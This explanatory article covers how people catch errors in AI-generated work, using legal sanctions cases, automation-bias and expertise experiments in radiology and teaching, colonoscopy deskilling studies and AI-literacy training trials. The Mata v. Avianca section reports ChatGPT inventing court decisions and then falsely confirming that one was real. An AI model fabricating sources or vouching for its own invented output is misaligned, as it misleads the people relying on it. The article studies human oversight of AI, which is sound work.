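# Catching errors in AI-generated work: trained reviewers or checks built into the workflow

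## What does checking an AI's output involve, and how is success measured?

AI systems draft diagnoses, legal briefs, reports and computer programs, and the people who use the drafts usually remain responsible for them. Verification means checking an AI output against evidence, or against one's own work, before using it. It aims to prevent escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that pass every check and go into use. The law sometimes requires a person in this role, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems, but there is much less agreement on what makes that person effective. Training might be enough if catching errors depends on knowledge and practice. But if tired and hurried people miss errors however well they know the work, the check has to be built into the workflow so that it does not depend on anyone's vigilance.

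### The steps of a check

A reviewer has to decide to check, find evidence that does not come from the AI, notice where the output and the evidence disagree, and act on the disagreement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a similar list of requirements for human oversight: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to step in, and stepping in must be feasible at that moment. They leave out the decision to check because they assume an organisation has assigned someone to do it. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot at work often has not been assigned to check the answer.

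In an American lawsuit against the airline Avianca, Roberto Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it generated court decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document that cited them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) described what each lawyer had done and sanctioned them both.

LoDuca never decided to check. He read the document for "flow" and large grammatical errors but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. He surely had the skill to look up a citation, and he seems to have had the time, since the court had already granted an extra month.

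Independent evidence was harder to get. The firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the big commercial databases of case law, and the service it did use gave limited access to federal cases. Training in careful reading would not have fixed this lack of opportunity. Schwartz still had some way to check, because he knew of free websites that display a decision when one enters its citation. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese", one of the invented decisions, was a real case, and got the answer that it was, but this was not independent evidence because it came from the source of the error.

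Schwartz searched for "Varghese" elsewhere and could not find it. He explained the discrepancy away by reasoning that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. He testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make a case up. If that was true, he lacked AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how these systems work and where they fail. Castel accepted only part of the story and found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, based partly on "conscious avoidance".

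Avianca's lawyers then checked the filing themselves, and their reply of 15 March 2023 named seven decisions that they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded the reply without reading it. Nobody withdrew the filing, and Schwartz first acknowledged the fabrication on 25 May, after the judge had ordered the lawyers to produce the cases and then to explain themselves. Better training in finding errors would not have helped at this stage, because Avianca's lawyers had already found them.

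Reviewers who miss an error often say they were rushed, and that explanation should be checked too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer with a thirty-year career testified that he had overwritten his draft, panicked, and used AI to catch up without verifying the quotations. The judge did not believe him, because the lawyer had filed on 23 December, a week before the deadline. The opinions he cited were real, but several of the quotations did not appear in them, so a reviewer who confirmed only that each case existed would have found little wrong.

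Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that skilled professionals accept plausible but wrong outputs when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them, or when nobody has taught them where a system is prone to error. Teaching helps with the lack of knowledge but does little about the lack of time or resources.

### The reviewer and the workflow

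Individual skill includes a reviewer's subject knowledge, AI literacy and practice at finding errors. A system-level control is a check built into the workflow, such as a required step, a second reviewer or an automatic test, that does not depend on the reviewer choosing to be careful.

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) made a closely related distinction for medicine. The person approach attributes errors to an individual's forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness, and tries to correct the individual. The system approach assumes that people make mistakes even in the best organisations. It treats errors as consequences of earlier conditions in the system, and focuses on changing those conditions and building defences that contain the damage. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the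 holes line up, so a second layer helps only to the extent that it fails on different items from the first.

Some holes come from what Reason called active failures, which are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the work. Others come from latent conditions created by designers and managers, which can lie dormant for years. His examples of latent conditions include time pressure, understaffing, inadequate equipment, fatigue and inexperience. A law firm whose database barely covers federal cases also has a latent condition.

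Reason's person approach includes both training and rules, since he lists retraining and "writing another procedure" among its remedies. After the *Fivehouse* hearing was ordered, the United States Attorney sent his staff a memo telling them to verify every quotation with their own eyes, and made them take two courses on professional conduct. The memo is an organisational rule, but it works only if each lawyer chooses to follow it. Filing software that rejected any quotation it could not match to the cited opinion would be a system-level control. Reason's system approach targets the person as well as the team, the task, the workplace and the institution, and he noted that the safest organisations train their workers to recognise errors and recover from them.

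Reason's article is an argument, not an experiment, and relies on studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres with unusually few accidents. Those organisations combine training, culture and engineered defences, so their records cannot show how much each contributes to safety.

### Automation bias

Reviewers of AI work also risk automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Researchers call the first an error of commission, such as when a radiologist reports a tumour because the software marked healthy tissue. The second is an error of omission, such as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour because the software marked nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found evidence of both: readers' accuracy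 fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong and when the AI missed a cancer. That evidence comes from small or non-randomised studies, so the size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain.

Omissions are harder to check for than false statements, which give the reviewer something to look up. To find what the AI left out, the reviewer has to reread the scan or source document from scratch.

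Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance is the act of accepting a wrong AI output. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct output or changing it needlessly. A measure of checking has to count both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong.

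Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 5% of them are wrong, so that 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% finds 30 of the errors, and 20 escape. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, the same reviewer flags 38 sound outputs. In general:

escaped errors = N × e × (1 − s)

Here N is the number of outputs, e the share that are wrong and s the catch rate. The number of false alarms is N × (1 − e) × f, where f is the false-alarm rate.

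The formula separates the model's performance from the reviewer's. The error rate e is specific to one model and task, and it changes with a new model. If a better model halved e to 2.5%, escaped errors would fall from 20 to 10 even if the reviewer caught the same share of errors as before. That share may drop, however, because reviewers can become less alert when errors are rare. A fall in escaped errors is therefore evidence that training worked only if e stayed the same.

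Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure here. When most outputs are right, it mostly reflects how often the reviewer accepts an output. The reviewer in the example gives 942 correct verdicts out of 1,000, or 94.2%. Someone who accepts everything unread scores 95% but misses all 50 errors.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

The catch rate also has a weakness, because a reviewer can raise it to 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones separately from the general readiness to flag. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI.

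The theory supposes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for wrong outputs than for right ones, with overlap between the two groups. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The decision criterion, written c, is the strength of impression at which the reviewer starts to flag. In the simplest version both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the two rates are enough to calculate both numbers:

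d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

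The reviewer in the example has a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of about 0.75. The table compares this person with others who check the same 1,000 outputs.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors | Sound outputs flagged | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | undefined |
| The worked example | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 | 94.2% | 2.0 | 0.75 |
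| More suspicious | 80% | 12.3% | 10 | 116 | 87.4% | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Very suspicious | 90% | 23.5% | 5 | 223 | 77.2% | 2.0 | −0.28 |
| Better at discriminating | 80% | 4% | 10 | 38 | 95.2% | 2.6 | 0.45 |

Two of these reviewers halve the number of errors that escape, from 20 to 10. The one who is better at telling errors from correct work does this without raising more false alarms. The more suspicious one raises 78 more, nearly eight for each additional error caught, and only about a quarter of that reviewer's flags mark a real error.

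Suspicion can still be worth its price. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule for where to set the threshold. A reviewer should flag an output once the impression it gives is β times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one, where

β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (stake in a right output ÷ stake in a wrong output)

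The stake in a right output is the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of a false alarm. The stake in a wrong output is the benefit of catching it plus the harm of missing it. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the criterion in the worked example is best when the stake in a wrong output is about four times the stake in a right one, and the more suspicious reviewer's criterion is best when it is about fourteen times. A ratio of fourteen looks low for a court filing, where a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve and a fabricated case can end a career, but it would be far too high for a spelling suggestion.

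A study can misreport a shift in the criterion as a gain in skill. Peh and colleagues point out that a test that scores only caught errors rewards suspicion, so they also score how people respond to true but surprising statements placed beside the errors. (They are developing a commercial test of this kind, but the point does not depend on it.) Tests with few errors also need a correction, because someone who catches three out of three has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, giving 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. The same correction applies to false alarms.

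Greater trust in an AI can also be mistaken for better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from the model GPT-5.1. They chose listings for which the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with written explanations. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) because it accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but it also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%).

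Applying the formulas above to those figures gives a d′ of about 0.3 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, while c rises from about 0.3 to 0.6. The extra information mostly made people more willing to agree, which improves accuracy when the advice is usually right. Accepting every piece of advice would have scored 75%, better than either group. The drop in overriding is the less certain part of the result, because the differences on wrong advice across all four groups in the experiment could have arisen by chance.

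Even d′ can reflect workload as well as skill. A reviewer who reads every output properly might catch 90% of errors with 2% false alarms, a d′ of about 3.3. If a heavy workload leads this person to approve half the outputs unread, the catch rate falls to 45%, the false-alarm rate to 1%, and d′ to about 2.2. The reviewer appears to have become worse at telling right from wrong, but is just as accurate as before on the outputs they read. To separate a skill problem from a workload problem, a study has to record which outputs reviewers examined, or vary their knowledge and their time independently.

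## Does knowing the subject protect a reviewer from the AI's errors?

Researchers can test how far subject knowledge protects a reviewer by giving the same wrong advice to reviewers with different levels of it. Many of these experiments come from radiology, where doctors at every stage of training read the same kinds of scan.

### Radiologists and misleading suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to a finding that strongly suggests cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

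When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience made almost no difference unless the suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the value of experience. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, overall accuracy would be about 77% for the least experienced group and 80% for the most experienced, although the most experienced group does more than twice as well when there is an error to catch.

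The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have done unaided. Part of the drop may come from losing the help of a right suggestion. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Because the experiment used no real model, newer models do not make its finding about people out of date, but only change how often radiologists see wrong suggestions.

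A more recent experiment suggests that training offers more protection. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. They all read 15 invented cases, which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked. Each case included an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was either sound or misleading. The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones for the same cases by 33 to 80 percentage points.

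The residents had to recommend what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. Misleading estimates cut the early residents' rate of correct recommendations from 77.3% to 45.3%, and from 92% to 48% in cases with cancer. The advanced residents' rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

With ten people in each group, the size of this protective effect is very uncertain. The residents also filled in an online form unsupervised, so they could have looked things up. Still, they surprisingly withstood bad advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment, and the material may explain why. The residents read written reports that already described what the scan showed, so someone who knew the rules could work out the right step and see that the estimate did not fit. A radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide what is there, and a suggestion can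 influence that decision. The misleading estimates the residents saw were also far off and made up half of those shown.

Experts can resist wrong advice on real images too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. In some scans the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. A false mark of this kind points to a particular spot, which a specialist can examine and recognise as a normal variation.

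When the AI misses something, it marks no spot for the reviewer to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten professional readers from the breast-screening service of Britain's National Health Service. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and used scans with unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate at best.

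### Teachers who could see the right grade

Knowing the subject also doesn't protect reviewers who fail to act on what they know. Among the radiology residents who put a case in the right BI-RADS category despite a misleading estimate, 19.4% still recommended the step the estimate implied. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied this problem with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece, who had taught for about 20 years on average.

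Each teacher saw one student's exercise in a suitable subject, with a list stating which of its five answers were right. Beside it stood a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI grading system. In the harsh version four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved, and the researchers calculated

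fairness gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|

A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

In the harsh version, the average gap was 1.38 points when the grade seemed to come from a colleague and 1.58 when it seemed to come from an AI, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap under the colleague's name. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%, which is the figure they put forward. In the lenient version, the gaps were 1.93 under the colleague's name and 1.81 under the AI's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

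The AI label accounts for only a small part of what went uncorrected. When the teachers were told that a colleague had given the harsh grade, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place, compared with just over half when they were told it came from an AI. Some may have had their own reasons for the grade they chose, but many probably stayed near the number they had been shown. Sánchez cites a similar result from medicine, where the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. People seem to over-rely on AI partly because they tend to defer to any answer that someone has already proposed.

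More years of teaching did not significantly reduce the effect of the AI label. The effect on harsh grades was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning". The paper advises caution about these differences because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap. Everyone in the experiment was a teacher, so it cannot show whether non-teachers would have done worse.

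The paper suggests that teachers read strictness as a sign of competence in an AI, but the support for this is weak. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade, and in both versions they rated the human grader as more able than the AI.

The list of right and wrong answers showed teachers what the fair grade was, so the experiment measured whether they would overrule a proposed grade and hardly tested whether they could find an error. More knowledge of mathematics or history would not have helped them. The researchers are now developing a course on overseeing AI, which is different from training in a subject.

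### Tutors who were only more suspicious

People with relevant experience may overrule an AI more often without being any better at telling when it is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers from the website Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. After a short lesson on the subject, everyone judged 20 examples without help and 80 with advice from a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers chose the examples so that the advice was right 80% of the time.

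On average across the four conditions with advice, the tutors accepted 70% of the wrong advice and the crowd workers 80%. But the tutors also rejected more of the right advice, 18% against 11%. Because most of the advice was right, the tutors' extra caution left them correct less often overall, 72% of the time against 76% for the crowd workers.

The tutors were no better than the crowd workers at telling right advice from wrong. If each rejection of the advice counts as a flag, d′ is about 0.4 for both groups. The tutors were more willing to reject advice, with a criterion c of about 0.7, compared with 1.0 for the crowd workers. These values are rough because they come from group averages. If both groups kept behaving the same way, the tutors would judge more of the advice correctly than the crowd workers only if more than about 42% of it was wrong.

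The tutors may not have had much expertise to begin with. They were 22 years old on average, and without the AI they did no better than the crowd workers (69.6% correct against 71.4%). The experiment therefore provides little evidence about experts who are better at the task, but it is a reason not to take a job title as proof of skill.

It also shows error correlation, the tendency of two checkers to go wrong on the same items. Without any advice, both groups misjudged more than half of the examples that GPT-4 got wrong, where a human check was most needed, but only about a quarter of those it got right.

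The table compares the three experiments that report accuracy under both right and wrong advice. The radiology residents' figures are for their recommendations.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
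| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowd workers | 89% | 20% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tutors | 82% | 30% |

Expertise seems to help most when the reviewer can reach a confident answer from the evidence alone, as the advanced residents could from a written report. It helps less when the evidence leaves room for judgement, when the AI has left something out, or when the reviewer knows the answer but hesitates to overrule the AI. This is an interpretation of results from experiments that differ in many ways, and none of them tested it directly.

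### Does the expertise last?

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first every day gets less practice at working out an answer alone, and reviewers need that skill to catch what the AI has missed.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced ENDO-AID, Olympus software that marks possible polyps on the screen. It was switched on for some days and off for others.

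The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the study had no comparison group of centres that didn't use AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI.

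These new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and symptoms, but they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high figure tends to be followed by one closer to the average.

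Detection in the second period was only 25.3% even with the AI switched on. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with endoscopists whose unaided performance has already declined. A change in the patients would produce the same figures, since it would lower detection both with and without the AI.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. The paper argues that other trends over time are unlikely to explain the drop, because the abilities of such experienced people would be unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes a real loss of skill in three months less likely, and a loss of attention or effort more likely. The paper also suggests that people who are used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. The difference matters in practice because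 lost attention and lost skill need different remedies.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another reading, skill reallocation, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. On this reading, when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if an institution lets its staff lose the skills they need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying in the same journal, described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

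A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of GI Genius, Medtronic's AI detection system. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven inexperienced ones went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

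This is better evidence on lasting loss, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might be real but temporary. Their measure also excludes the smallest polyps. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any decline there was probably in detecting less serious growths, which the Norwegian measure could partly miss. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI while they had it, and if they paid it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it. Among the inexperienced, about 17 months of extra practice between the first and final phases could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

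A Japanese study found a similar result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years, during which half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Again, growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

The detection rate may also be the wrong measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. However, the researchers had matched the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics but had not assigned them at random, so the patients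 in the rooms without AI may have had more cancer to begin with.

None of these studies measured whether endoscopists became worse at noticing the AI's errors. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works periods with and without AI in random order. Such a trial could separate the effect of the AI from the effects of changes in the patients or the season. If it included cases that the AI was known to have missed, it could also measure how often endoscopists catch such errors.

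## Can people be trained to catch AI errors?

Subject expertise takes years to develop, so an employer who wants better checking soon is more likely to offer training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate AI output. Researchers have tested training ranging from a two-sentence warning to a 20-hour course. The most informative experiments compare trained and untrained people and show them both right and wrong AI answers, to test whether training helps people tell the two apart or only makes them more suspicious of every answer.

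### A short text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text that took students about four minutes to read. They randomly divided 36 Estonian students in their last year of secondary school into two groups. Both groups read a general introduction to ChatGPT. One group's text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its typical mistakes with screenshots of real ones, and gave advice on using it. In October 2024 the students worked through eight maths puzzles, each with a solution written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the solutions were wrong.

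The students adopted 52.1% of the wrong solutions. The rate was 48.7% for those who had read the longer text and 55.9% for the others, which is not a significant difference. Readers of the longer text also rejected more of the right solutions, 36.8% against 19.1%. By a rough calculation that counts each rejection as a flag, the longer text made students more likely to flag solutions in general (criterion c was about 0.15, compared with 0.5 in the other group) but no better at telling wrong solutions from right ones (d′ was about 0.4, compared with 0.7).

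The experiment was too small to show that the text doesn't work. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the adoption of wrong solutions to a rise of about 13. The rise in rejected right solutions is statistically significant, but the procedure may have inflated it. Students had to say whether they would use ChatGPT's solution before they could give their own answer, and the researchers then removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. When ChatGPT was right, a student who only wanted to try the puzzle alone counted as rejecting a right solution and could no longer get the puzzle right.

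One of the wrong solutions gave the weight of an object as minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students adopted it. Knowing that a weight can't be negative takes no understanding of language models, so many of these students probably didn't follow the working. The text did not slow students down, since both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each solution. Students also often rejected a wrong solution without finding the right answer. Of the 144 times they faced a wrong solution, they adopted it 75 times, rejected it but chose another wrong answer 47 times, and reached the right answer only 22 times.

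Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel (2023) used a five-minute introduction to AI, and Chiang and Yin (2021) warned participants that a model's performance drops on unfamiliar data. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

Reading about AI can also make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a plan for an experiment with programmers, describes an earlier experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which reading about AI raised the rate at which people delegated to it by 14.1 percentage points. The AI in the Pinski experiment generally improved people's results, so delegating more may have been sensible. But a course that teaches people to use a good system appropriately can still leave them less prepared for its mistakes.

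### Warnings

A warning takes even less time than a text, and there is better evidence that it helps. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from images of dark and light cells, based only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 images. It was wrong about ten, which all had the same 60/40 mix of colours, and right about the rest. The participants then classified 25 more images without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up its mistake.

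The first experiment had 175 university students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second experiment, about half of 198 people recruited online saw a general warning that AI systems can make biased or wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that saw the warning but had no AI. The table gives the error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

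| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% (no AI) | 6% |

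In the first two experiments, warned people accepted roughly half as much wrong advice as unwarned people. In the third, the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. The third experiment was a planned replication of the second, so it is reasonable to combine the two. Across both, warned people accepted about 24% of the wrong advice and unwarned people about 32%. That is a good reduction for a two-sentence warning, but most of the over-reliance remains, since people without the AI got only 4% of these images wrong.

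The warning also caused very few false alarms. When the AI was right, every group that used it made errors on only about 1% to 2% of the images. But the images were easy to classify, so participants, like the Greek teachers who had a list of the right and wrong answers, mainly had to act on what they could already see. To catch a misread scan, a reviewer also needs the knowledge to recognise it, which a warning cannot provide.

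People told the AI's error rate did not differ significantly from people told its accuracy, though Vicente and Matute recommend giving the error rate. In the third experiment, warned and unwarned people also did not differ significantly in their errors after the AI was switched off. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning protects people's later, unaided judgement. Unwarned people did make significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not, but this is less relevant than the direct comparison between the warned and unwarned groups.

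People in these experiments also followed bad advice from a system whose reliability they estimated quite accurately. In the first experiment, the group told nothing about accuracy estimated that 22% of the advice was wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than either of the other groups' estimates, but it accepted more wrong advice than they did.

### Teaching where one model fails

A more specific kind of training tells people which questions a model tends to get wrong. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo and a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but people who had learned the model's weaknesses did not answer more accurately with its help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, since people may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still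 follow it because they have no better answer.

Researchers asked 20 people (doctoral students in language technology and their friends) whether they would use an AI model for each of 20 questions. The researchers then taught them descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and asked again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the model would fail. The study had no untrained group and used the same questions both times, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again. The lesson also misled people on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not fit.

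Even if people learn such a lesson perfectly, its value depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Stringham and colleagues define two measures for a group of similar questions:

coverage = model's errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = model's errors in the group ÷ model's right answers in the group

They applied these to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each one tests, and looked for skills with at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such weak spots, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

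A reviewer who learned to distrust every answer in GPT-4o's weak spot would therefore catch about one error in nine, and might flag up to two right answers for each wrong one. Sorting the problems differently could reveal other weak spots. But a better model may have fewer error patterns to teach reviewers, and trainers would have to look for them again after every update.

### Practice in questioning the answer

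Some courses teach a way of working that should stay useful as models change. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and discussed common faults in the models' answers. Then, in small groups, they practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the result, and revising the prompt or continuing the conversation if needed.

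Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed. The analysis covers 116 pupils, 76 who had attended the workshop and 40 who had not.

The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers scored somewhat higher, 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

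These results are encouraging for a two-hour workshop, but attendance depended on the school's timetable rather than random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker or less motivated than the rest, leaving them out would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Part of the effect may also reflect general suspicion, because the workshop group accepted slightly fewer of the complete prompts too (74.4% against 79.2%). Its ability to tell good prompts from bad was not significantly better (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28).

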